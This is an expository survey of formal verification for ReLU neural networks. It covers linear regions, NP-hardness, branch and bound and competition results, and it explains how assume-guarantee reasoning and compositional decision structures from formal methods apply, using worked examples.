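# Compositional and incremental verification of piecewise-linear neural networks

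## Piecewise-linear networks and what verifying them involves

Neural network verification tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set. It is part of formal methods, the mathematical study of whether systems meet their specifications. Testing cannot provide such a proof, since even a network with two real-valued inputs has infinitely many cases to test, and image classifiers are notorious for changing their answer after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. When other kinds of system are too large to analyse whole, researchers in formal methods have long proved things about the parts and combined the proofs. In 2023 Maximilian Schlüter, Gerrit Nolte, Alnis Murtovi and Bernhard Steffen, computer scientists at TU Dortmund, argued that neural networks need the same approach. Whether it works for them depends on what kind of mathematical object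 a network is.

### Affine maps, ReLU and linear regions

A typical neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, x ↦ Wx + b, which multiplies the numbers by fixed weights (the matrix W), adds up the results and adds constants (the vector b). Applying one affine map after another gives another affine map, so a network with only affine layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Each layer therefore also applies an activation function to every number separately. The standard choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is on when its input z is positive and off otherwise.

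An input's activation pattern is the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. A ReLU that is on passes its input through unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero, so once the pattern is fixed, the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. Each ReLU also contributes one linear inequality that an input must satisfy to produce that pattern, so the inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, a set with flat sides. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many polyhedra, called linear regions, and it computes a single affine function on each.

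A network with two ReLUs is enough to see this. It takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and computes

h1 = ReLU(x − y), h2 = ReLU(y − x), output = h1 + h2.

The output is |x − y|. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, use this function as their running example because it is a continuous version of exclusive or: it gives 0 at (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 at (1,0) and (0,1). No affine function can do that. Any affine f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1), and here the left side is 0 and the right side 2. At the input (1,0) the two ReLUs receive 1 and −1, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and the output is 1. Two ReLUs allow four patterns:

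| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x > y | x − y |
| off | on | x < y | y − x |
| off | off | x = y | 0 |
| on | on | none | – |

The linear regions are the two triangles on either side of the diagonal, which is their common edge. The last pattern would require both x > y and y > x.

### Properties, and what counts as a proof

A property consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and it holds if every input that satisfies the precondition gives an output that satisfies the postcondition. For the example network, one property is that the output is at most 1 for every (x, y) in the unit square. Verifiers usually test the property's negation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a region of inputs and a region of undesired outputs, and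 the verifier checks whether any input in the first region gives an output in the second. The answer is SAT if such a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, in which case the property holds.

The standard case is local robustness, which requires every input within a distance ε of a reference input, usually an image, to receive the same label as the reference. Suppose the example network labels an input 1 when its output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and each coordinate of the reference input (1,0) may move by up to ε inside the unit square. The worst case is (1 − ε, ε), with output 1 − 2ε, so the label is robust exactly when ε ≤ 0.25. A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one reference input and does not show that the network is robust around others.

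A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Many methods give up completeness for speed by using an overapproximation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. If this set contains no bad output, the property holds. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output.

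Interval arithmetic is the crudest version. In the example, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is too weak to show that the output never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because it uses the ranges of h1 and h2 separately, although the two are never large together. Linear bounds keep more information about how h1 and h2 depend on x and y. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h1 ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (y − x + 1)/2. When the two bounds are added, x and y cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1.

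### Why exact answers are hard to get

Since the network is affine on each region, one could in principle list all activation patterns and check each with a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns, so even 300 ReLUs, a small network by current standards, allow about 10^90.

Many of these patterns match no input, as the table above shows, but no known method avoids the explosion in general. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that the problem is NP-complete. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), their proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, into questions about ReLU networks. A quick general method for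 finding counterexamples would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Copies of the running example, the |x − y| network, can be combined into a hard problem. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each node of a graph and places one copy of the network on each edge. The largest possible sum of the outputs equals the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes. This quantity, known as the maximum cut, is NP-hard to compute. The two are equal because the sum is convex in each number separately, so each number can be moved to either 0 or 1 without lowering the sum, and every edge then contributes 0 or 1. The difficulty comes entirely from the inputs that the copies share. In a triangle, for example, each of the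 three copies has a maximum of 1, so bounding them separately gives a total of 3, but the true maximum is 2 because at least two of the three nodes must have the same value when all are 0 or 1.

Later results have ruled out several ways to avoid this hardness. For example, Soltanalian shows that hard instances do not depend on finely tuned weights, because adding random noise to every weight does not help in the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network perturbed in this way. The theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

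For networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that solves linear programs region by region and runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons. The exponent grows with the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, which have at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. They prove that listing the regions one by one is essentially the best general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture about how much time satisfiability problems require.

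All of this assumes fixed weights. If the weights can also drift, as they do in analog hardware, the constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown activations and are no longer linear. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), current complete verifiers cannot handle that problem.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers combine overapproximation with case distinctions. A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds on the output for the whole query. If the bounds exclude every bad output, the property holds. If the verifier finds a concrete input that violates the property, it reports the input and stops. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU that the bounds leave undecided and splits the query into two subproblems, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. Each subproblem has one fewer non-linearity, which allows tighter bounds. The verifier treats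 each subproblem the same way, dropping those whose bounds exclude a violation and splitting the rest again. The property holds once no subproblem remains open. In the worst case, the tree of cases has a leaf for each of the 2^n patterns, so efficiency depends on closing branches early.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network similar to the running example. It computes max(x, y) as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) on the unit square, and the task is again to show that the output never exceeds 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 2 and linear bounds give 3/2, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Where y ≥ x, the second ReLU is on and the output is x + (y − x) = y. Where y ≤ x, it is off and the output is x. Both are at most 1, so the two cases complete the proof.

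The number of splits needed depends heavily on what one splits on. Some tools instead halve the range of one input coordinate at a time. If x is confined to ever narrower intervals just below 1 while y keeps its full range, the bound after n halvings is (2^n + 2)/(2^n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. This happens because the boundary between the regions is diagonal, so cuts parallel to the axes never line up with it. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Hjort and Rezine needed up to a hundred times fewer splits when they cut along the boundaries of ReLUs.

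Branch and bound divides the problem into cases by fixing a few ReLUs, but each case still includes every layer from input to output. Assume-guarantee reasoning would instead divide the network into parts, with each part's guarantee serving as the next part's assumption.

### How large a network verifiers now handle

The best evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. It grew from eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, to eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks a year later. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International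 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how unevenly that success is spread:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
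| TinyImageNet | Residual image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 benchmark has few instances, and some of them perturb only a single pixel, so its figure is weaker evidence of scalability than it looks. For the two residual benchmarks, the proposers had already removed the instances that a basic method could verify. Training also affects difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances drawn from classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable and chosen to include very hard cases.

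Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which bounds leave more ReLUs undecided. The leading tools still solved all 120 instances, but NeuralSAT, which ranked fourth overall, solved 108.

Verifiers can also be unsound. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including the winner, which had one. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the ViT benchmark, far more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples, so it may fail to expose an unsound tool, and ACT has ten recorded errors elsewhere. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while networks run in rounded arithmetic, and the two can disagree very close to a boundary.

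The competition has mostly used single networks. One of its benchmarks was originally a database index in which one network selects which of several others to use. Its proposers found this cascade awkward or impossible to verify with the tools, so they trained one larger network instead. The new specification format of 2026 allows several networks in one property.

### Networks that are not piecewise linear

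Convolutions, average pooling and residual connections are affine operations, and max pooling and leaky ReLU are piecewise linear, so the theory covers the classic image classifiers and many small controllers. It does not cover smooth activations such as sigmoid, tanh and GELU, because their graphs are curved. It also does not cover attention, the core operation of the transformers behind today's language models, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes some of them through softmax, which involves exponentials.

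Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can still enclose curved functions between straight lines and split where the enclosure is too loose. But a curved function has no finite list of regions on which it is affine, so a method that needs the exact list can at best work on an approximation. Verifiers also seem to be some way from handling standard transformers. The proposers of the competition's vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced the standard layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is affine after training.

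## Compositional reasoning and incremental construction in formal methods

Researchers in formal methods encountered exponential growth in concurrent systems long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. In these systems, such as communication protocols and spacecraft software, many components run side by side and exchange signals. The researchers developed two ways to avoid analyzing the whole system at once. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves something about each component and combines the proofs. Incremental construction builds a model of the whole system by adding one component at a time and simplifying after each addition. The 2023 argument about neural networks draws on both.

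### State explosion

The usual model of a component is a labelled transition system, which has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and transitions labelled with actions. When two components run in parallel, they perform shared actions together and other actions independently. A state of the combined system consists of one state from each component, so the number of possible states is the product of the components' state counts. Ten components with ten states each can have up to 10^10 combined states. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking, which explores every reachable state to see whether any is forbidden. A network's activation patterns multiply in the same way, with each ReLU acting as a component with two states.

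As a small example, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, take a communication channel with two components of three states each:

| Component | Actions it repeats, in order |
|---|---|
| Input | input, send, ack |
| Output | send, output, ack |

Input accepts a piece of data and sends it on. Output receives it, produces it at the other end and acknowledges that it has finished. The two share the actions send and ack. The channel reaches only four of the nine possible pairs of states, because it can only repeat the sequence input, send, output, ack. The property to prove, Order, requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. A model checker can easily visit four states, but the example also shows how to prove Order without combining the components.

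### The assume-guarantee rule

Input cannot ensure Order alone, because it has no control over outputs. If its partner acknowledged a send without producing an output, Input would accept a second input and the property would fail. Any useful claim about Input therefore needs an assumption about its surroundings. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ expresses such a claim: every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For two components, the simplest rule is this:

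If ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩.

The word "true" stands for the absence of any assumption, and ∥ for running in parallel.

For the channel, M1 is Input, M2 is Output and P is Order. A suitable assumption A concerns only the actions send, output and ack. It requires an output directly after each send and allows outputs at no other time. After accepting an input, Input performs a send and waits for an ack. By A, the next of the three actions is an output, and a second output cannot follow it. The next must therefore be the ack, after which Input can accept new data. Exactly one output thus falls between consecutive inputs, so Input satisfies Order under A. Output satisfies A because it repeats send, output, ack. The channel therefore satisfies Order.

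The rule is sound because running M2 alongside another component can remove some of its behaviour but never add any. If M2 satisfies A alone, the combined system therefore satisfies A too, and the check on M1 then gives P. The rule is also trivially complete, since M2 itself can always serve as the assumption, but that choice saves no work. A useful A is simpler than M2 and still strong enough for the check on M1 to succeed. In the channel example, A has two states and Output has three, so the saving is small, but the same A would work if Output had a thousand internal states behind its three visible actions.

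A poor choice of A can make the proof fail even though the property holds. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace Output with a variant that accepts several sends before it produces an output. This variant violates A, but the channel still satisfies Order because Input never sends twice without an ack in between. The weakest assumption permits exactly those environments in which M1 satisfies P, so M2 satisfies it if and only if the whole system satisfies P. If M2 violates a stricter assumption, the system may still satisfy P.

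With more than two components, the rule becomes a chain in which M1 satisfies P under an assumption A1, M2 satisfies A1 under an assumption A2, and so on, until the last component satisfies the remaining assumption unconditionally. This pattern suits neural networks because each layer depends only on the layers before it. The verifier CoVeNN applies the pattern to blocks of layers.

### Finding assumptions automatically

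The assume-guarantee rule is easy to use once someone has supplied the assumption A. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that it offered no instant solutions, because success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions of the components. For years people did this by hand, which limited the method's use in practice.

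Păsăreanu and colleagues instead used a learning algorithm, L-star, to construct the weakest assumption as a finite automaton. L-star, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown automaton by querying whether it accepts a given sequence of actions and whether a conjectured automaton is correct. If the conjecture is wrong, the algorithm receives a counterexample. In their method, a model checker answers the queries.

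To answer a question about a single sequence, the model checker runs M1 along it and looks for a violation of P. A conjectured assumption A goes through up to three steps:

1. The model checker checks M1 under A. If P can fail, A permits too much, and the learner has to rule out the offending sequence.
2. If M1 passes, the model checker checks M2 against A. If M2 passes as well, the rule applies and the proof is complete.
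3. If M2 has a behaviour that A forbids, the model checker replays it on M1. If P fails, this is a genuine error in the system. If P holds, A was too strict, and the learner has to allow the sequence.

On the channel, the learner's first conjecture has one state and forbids all outputs. The model checker refutes it with the sequence input, send, ack, input, in which two inputs occur with no output between them. The second conjecture has two states and differs from the assumption given above only in allowing a second send straight after the first, which Input never performs. Both checks succeed. With the variant of Output, the learner needs two more rounds and ends at the weakest assumption.

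The procedure always terminates with the right answer. Each conjecture has more states than the one before, and none has more than the weakest assumption, so if the weakest assumption has n states, the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. But n may be large, because L-star produces deterministic automata, which have at most one transition per label from each state. These can need exponentially more states than a non-deterministic automaton that accepts the same sequences. The search for an assumption can therefore take more computation than the analysis it was meant to avoid.

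### How often decomposition pays

Automation allowed larger tests of the method. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, asked whether assume-guarantee reasoning has any advantage over monolithic verification, which analyses the system as a whole. They tried every way of dividing each system into two groups of components, so that an unlucky choice would not skew the results. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks.

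Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a property on a larger system than monolithic verification could in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke call the results discouraging, though useful as a guide to further research. In the 2006 conference version, they had put it more strongly, writing that the finding raised doubts about the usefulness of the approach.

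Păsăreanu and colleagues describe part of the same study more favourably. It included four properties of Gas Station, a model of a self-service filling station, and nine of Chiron, a model of a graphical user interface. They write that for most of these properties, learning did better than monolithic verification and needed assumptions of only one state. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they may be measuring different things. A good division can save effort at sizes that both methods handle, yet run out of memory at only slightly larger sizes than the monolithic method does. If so, decomposition reduced the effort at a given size but did not stop the exponential growth.

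Păsăreanu and colleagues then tried to improve the assumptions for some of the properties on which learning had done badly, mainly by letting an assumption mention fewer actions. In a system of two clients and a server that grants access to a shared resource, the components communicate through eight actions, and learning with all eight gives an assumption of eight states. Four of the actions, the granting and cancelling of each client's reservation, are enough to prove that the clients never use the resource at the same time, and the assumption then has three states. The improved algorithm starts from the actions that appear in the property and adds others only when it encounters a false alarm. One test used a model of the Mars Exploration Rovers' flight software, in which several users compete for shared resources. With three users and the model divided into two parts, the original algorithm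 had reached an assumption of 377 states when it exceeded its limits, while the improved one finished in 12 seconds with 8 states.

The comparison with monolithic verification is less flattering. These are the results for the largest versions of each system, and for the rover model also the size before, with one assumption for each component in a chain:

| System and size | Learned assumptions | Monolithic |
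|---|---|---|
| Gas Station, 5 customers | 46.9 s, 5.3 MB | 0.8 s, 6.3 MB |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 6.6 s, 7.8 MB | 1.2 s, 13.4 MB |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | did not finish | 1.5 s, 15.7 MB |
| Rover software, 5 users | 35.2 s, 19.0 MB | 27.7 s, 14.2 MB |
| Rover software, 6 users | 91.8 s, 47.1 MB | ran out of memory |

Monolithic verification finished fifteen of the sixteen such comparisons across all sizes, and was faster in each of those fifteen. Only decomposition could verify the rover model with six users. The Gas Station and Chiron properties were chosen to be hard for learning, so they understate what it usually achieves. On the other hand, the experimenters had found a favourable order of the components offline by listing all possible orders, and some of the larger systems had too many orders to list. Decomposition's resource use grew more slowly as the systems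 grew, but the value of this trend depends on how soon decomposition overtakes monolithic verification, which it mostly had not done here.

Later work addresses how to divide a system and what form the assumptions should take. Zhu, He and colleagues, in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, call the choice of parts "a vexing problem" and try to solve it by data mining. Others divide a system finely and then regroup the pieces before verifying them, since both the grouping and the order of the checks affect how much computation is needed. Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, build the assumption from a coarse abstraction of a component, which they refine where a proof fails. Their assumptions need not be deterministic and so can be exponentially smaller than learned ones.

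More recently, Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply the idea to a different proof technique. An inductive invariant is a formula that holds at the start, that every step of the system preserves, and that implies the desired property. Such formulas are notoriously complicated, mainly, Dardik and Kang argue, because every step of the entire system must preserve them. They therefore give each component its own assumptions and guarantees. This suggests that the benefit of decomposition depends heavily on where one divides the system and how one describes the division. It does not overturn the 2008 result, which concerned learned assumptions and divisions into two parts.

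### Building the whole a part at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning never builds the combined system. Compositional minimisation does, and tries to keep it small throughout. It replaces a transition system by the smallest one that is equivalent for the purpose at hand, and does so after every composition:

reduce(M1 ∥ M2) = reduce(reduce(M1) ∥ reduce(M2)).

The equation holds if replacing a component with an equivalent one leaves the whole system equivalent to the original. The equivalence must also preserve the property being checked. Under these two conditions, the result is exactly what one would get by building the entire system first and reducing it at the end.

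Consider the channel again. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot see the sends and acks, so the channel's four states reduce to two, empty and full. Suppose twenty channels form a chain, each feeding the next. The full system has up to 4^20 states, about a trillion. Two reduced channels in a row have four states, but an item can move from one to the next unseen. The observer therefore cannot tell which channel holds a single item, and the four states reduce to three, for zero, one and two items. In general, a chain of k channels reduces to k + 1 states. Adding one channel at a time and reducing after each addition keeps every intermediate model to at most 40 states. The largest arises when the twentieth channel joins the reduced chain of nineteen, giving 20 × 2 = 40 states, which reduce to 21.

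A component modelled on its own may have many behaviours that the rest of the system would prevent. Suppose Output could store up to a thousand sends before handling them. A model of Output alone would need over a thousand states, but in the channel it would use only a few, since Input waits for an ack after each send. Krimm and Mounier, in *Compositional State Space Generation from Lotos Programs*, point out that an intermediate model can in the worst case be larger than the model of the whole system, which defeats the purpose of building the model compositionally.

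Bernhard Steffen, who co-wrote the 2023 argument, worked on a remedy with Susanne Graf around 1990. *Compositional Minimization of Finite State Systems Using Interface Specifications* (Graf, Steffen and Lüttgen, 1995) describes a method in which the designer specifies what a component's environment will allow, for example that two sends never occur without an ack between them. Before the component grows too large, the method removes all behaviour that this interface specification excludes. The specification is only a guess, so the reduced model marks each place where behaviour was removed. In the complete system, a mark disappears exactly when the removed behaviour was impossible. A bad guess can therefore waste effort but cannot produce a false proof.

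Krimm and Mounier extended the idea to LOTOS, a standard language for describing communication protocols, and also computed interfaces automatically from neighbouring components. Their operation never makes a component larger, leaves the behaviour of the complete system unchanged, and works without first building the component in full. However, the neighbours must be small enough to model and must constrain the component, and one operation cannot always apply all their constraints. For the remaining cases, Krimm and Mounier use interfaces that a user supplies. *Automatic Interface Generation for Compositional Verification* (2007) uses several case studies to examine the trade-off between the size of an interface and how much of the component it removes.

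Interface specifications and assumptions both describe what passes between a component and its surroundings, and they help only if they are much simpler than what they describe. Incremental construction and assume-guarantee reasoning both need such a description when components have behaviour that only their context rules out.

### Three uses of the word "incremental"

The literature uses "incremental" in at least three senses. Krimm and Mounier use it for building a model in steps, with a reduction after each step. This sense, called incremental construction, involves one system and one model, and the steps serve only to keep the work manageable.

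In other papers, an incremental method reuses facts learned from earlier queries about the same system, which spares the verifier some of the search. Elsaleh and colleagues do this for neural networks by reusing learned conflicts. Similar reuse may be possible when learning assumptions. The algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues restarts learning each time it adds actions to an assumption, and they propose reusing the earlier answers in future work.

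Work can also carry over from one version of a system to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention a use of L-star to check whether components remain compatible after an update. The assume-guarantee rule helps because it divides the proof along with the system. If someone modifies Output, the check on Input under A remains valid, and only the new Output needs checking against A. But the variant that accepts several sends fails that check, so the proof needs a weaker A, and Input needs checking again. How much of a proof can be reused depends on how much behavior A allowed beyond that of the original Output. Incremental verification includes reuse across both queries and versions.

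### The argument of 2023

Schlüter and colleagues adopted these methods because they wanted an exact model of a network that a person can follow. Their model is a decision structure, which is a tree or graph of linear tests with an affine function at each leaf. They acknowledge that other verifiers scaled better at the time. But those verifiers return a yes or a no, with at most individual counterexamples, while a decision structure can show every region of inputs in which a property fails. The structure may be exponentially larger than the network. They describe the translation as accepting a larger model in exchange for transparency, which turns verification and explanation into a problem of scale.

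They see three promising ways to deal with the size of the networks. First, training adjusts individual parameters locally and leaves a lot of noise in the network, and removing it might shrink the structure considerably. Second, networks are approximations anyway, so small changes to what they compute are acceptable if one can control their effect. Third, many modern architectures consist of sub-networks intended for different subtasks. Training them jointly blurs this division, which prevents compositional reasoning, but it may be possible to reinforce the division.

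To tell noise from substance, or to control the effect of a change, one has to know what the network computes, which is what the decision structure is supposed to show. The exact model therefore has to be built before it can be simplified, yet building it already requires simplification. Schlüter and colleagues call this a "hen/egg problem" and note that it is well known in formal methods. Krimm and Mounier had described the same difficulty for transition systems, where one wants the reduced model without first generating the full one. Schlüter and colleagues write that, despite all the heuristics and specialised techniques available, the answer is "compositionality and incremental construction". They conclude that researchers need to learn how to divide and conquer networks "in a semantics-aware fashion", guided by what the parts compute as well as by how the layers fit together.

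The argument is brief, and its authors do not list what it presupposes. The following five premises are a reconstruction:

1. Exact models of parts compose. Given decision structures for two consecutive parts of a network, one can compute a decision structure for both together, and it is still exact.
2. Reduction at each step keeps intermediate models manageable. Simplifying after every added layer holds the size down all the way to the output, as it does in the chain of channels.
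3. Boundaries admit short, provable and sufficient conditions. In a network, the earlier part takes the place of M2 in the assume-guarantee rule, and the later part takes the place of M1. The boundary condition must be much simpler than the earlier part, the earlier part must demonstrably satisfy it, and it must tell the verifier enough about the intermediate values to prove the postcondition from the later part alone.
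4. Work survives changes of query or network. What one has proved about a part stays usable when the question changes or when someone modifies another part. Improving a network through a series of small, controlled changes would otherwise mean starting again after each one.
5. Parts have meanings that conditions can express. It is easy to write that an output follows every send, because the designers of the channel gave each action a purpose. A semantics-aware division of a network likewise needs parts that compute something one can identify and state as a condition on their inputs and outputs.

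## Turning a network into a decision structure that can be composed

The first of the five premises is that exact models of consecutive parts compose. Schlüter and colleagues prove this for their decision structures for piecewise-linear networks.

### Linear tests inside, affine functions at the leaves

A typed affine decision structure (TADS) is a graph with one root and no cycles. Each inner node holds a linear test on the input, such as x > y, and has two successors, one for inputs that pass the test and one for inputs that fail it. Each leaf holds an affine function. To evaluate the structure, one starts at the root, follows the test results down to a leaf, and applies the leaf's function to the input. "Typed" refers to the numbers of inputs and outputs. When one structure feeds another, the first must have as many outputs as the second has inputs.

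The inputs that follow a given path form a polyhedron, so a decision structure is another way to write a piecewise-linear function. This function can have jumps, because neighbouring leaves need not give the same value where their regions meet. A decision structure can therefore output a label such as 0 or 1, which a ReLU network cannot do by itself because it is always continuous.

### Running the network on symbols

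Schlüter and colleagues derive the structure by symbolic execution, a technique from the 1970s for analysing programs. It runs a program on variables instead of numbers, explores both sides of every branch, and records the conditions that lead to each side. The technique suits ReLU networks unusually well because they have no loops and compute only affine functions between branches.

At each point one keeps track of the layers still to come, an affine map that gives the current values in terms of the original input, and a path condition. The execution starts with the identity map and the condition "true", and then applies three rules:

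1. At an affine layer, apply the layer to the current map.
2. At a ReLU, follow one branch on which it is on. Keep the map and add the condition that the ReLU's input is positive.
3. Follow a second branch on which it is off. Set the ReLU's coordinate in the map to zero and add the condition that its input is at most zero.

For the |x − y| network, with its ReLUs taken one at a time, this gives:

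| Point in the execution | Affine map | Path condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (x, y) | true |
| After the first affine layer | (x − y, y − x) | true |
| First ReLU on | (x − y, y − x) | x > y |
| First ReLU off | (0, y − x) | x ≤ y |
| First on, second on | (x − y, y − x) | x > y and y > x |
| First on, second off | (x − y, 0) | x > y and y ≤ x |
| First off, second on | (0, y − x) | x ≤ y and y > x |
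| First off, second off | (0, 0) | x ≤ y and y ≤ x |

(Schlüter and colleagues count a ReLU whose input is exactly 0 as on. This changes the bookkeeping on the diagonal but not the output.) The last affine layer adds the two coordinates, which turns the final four rows into 0, x − y, y − x and 0. Arranged by their tests, they form the decision structure:

```
x > y ?
├─ yes:  y > x ?
│        ├─ yes:  0        (no input gets here)
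│        └─ no:   x − y
└─ no:   y > x ?
         ├─ yes:  y − x
         └─ no:   0
```

The path to the first leaf is infeasible because it requires both x > y and y > x. One can therefore delete that leaf and the test above it, so three leaves remain.

Others had already executed networks this way on single inputs, which gives only the path that each input follows. The decision structure contains all the paths, so it describes the network on its whole input space.

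### The composition operator

Symbolic execution translates a network from front to back in one pass. The alternative is to translate the parts separately and combine the results. Write (p, l, r) for a node with test p, where l is the branch for inputs that pass and r the branch for the rest, and let α and β stand for leaves. If s is the structure of the first part and t that of the second, three rules define their composition s ▷ t:

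(p, l, r) ▷ t = (p, l ▷ t, r ▷ t)

α ▷ (p, l, r) = (p ∘ α, α ▷ l, α ▷ r)

α ▷ β = β ∘ α

The first rule descends through the tests of s, leaving them unchanged, until it reaches a leaf α. The second rule attaches a copy of t there, replacing each test p with p ∘ α. The test p applies to the output of the first part, and p ∘ α expresses the same test in terms of the original input. At each leaf of t, the third rule combines the two affine functions into one.

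A one-dimensional example shows why the rewriting matters. Suppose the first part doubles its input and the second computes ReLU(z − 1), which tests whether z > 1. Since z = 2x, the test has to become 2x > 1, or x > 0.5. If it were x > 1 instead, the structure would output 0 at x = 0.75, where the correct value is 0.5.

Adding two structures, like composing them, attaches a copy of the second under each leaf of the first, but it leaves all the tests unchanged and adds the affine functions at the leaves. The tests can stay unchanged because both structures receive the same input x. In a composition, the second structure receives the first one's output, so its tests must be updated. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, writes both operations as one schema with a slot for updating tests and another for updating leaves. Networks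 with residual connections need both operations, since a residual connection adds the input of a block to its output.

### Composing the running network by hand

Cutting the |x − y| network between its two ReLUs gives two halves that each contain a branch. The first half passes on two numbers, u = ReLU(x − y) and v = y − x. The second half outputs u + ReLU(v). Their structures are:

| Half | Test | Leaf if it holds | Leaf if it fails |
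|---|---|---|---|
| First | x > y | (u, v) = (x − y, y − x) | (u, v) = (0, y − x) |
| Second | v > 0 | u + v | u |

Composing the two structures keeps the test x > y and puts a copy of the second structure under each of its leaves. At both leaves v equals y − x, so the test v > 0 becomes y > x. Under the first leaf, u + v becomes (x − y) + (y − x) = 0, and u becomes x − y. Under the second, u + v becomes 0 + (y − x) = y − x, and u becomes 0. Symbolic execution produced the same four leaves in the same order.

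The two copies have the same test here because v does not pass through a ReLU in the first half, but copies usually differ. If the second half tested u > 0.5 instead, the test would become x − y > 0.5 under the first leaf and, under the second, 0 > 0.5, which no input can pass.

### Why layer-by-layer translation is exact

The composition theorem states that s ▷ t computes the function of t applied to the output of s. The proof follows the three rules. Let x be any input and α the leaf of s that it reaches. The composition keeps the tests of s, so x reaches the corresponding position in s ▷ t. Each rewritten test p ∘ α has the same result at x as the original test p has at α(x), so x takes the same path through the copy of t as α(x) takes through t. The path ends at some β ∘ α, whose value at x is β(α(x)), the output of t on α(x).

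Since a network is a chain of layers, one can translate it layer by layer with two building blocks. An affine layer is a structure with a single leaf and no tests, and a ReLU on one coordinate is a single test with two leaves. Composing these blocks in order gives a structure for the whole network, which computes the same function as the structure from symbolic execution. Another activation function only needs its own small structure.

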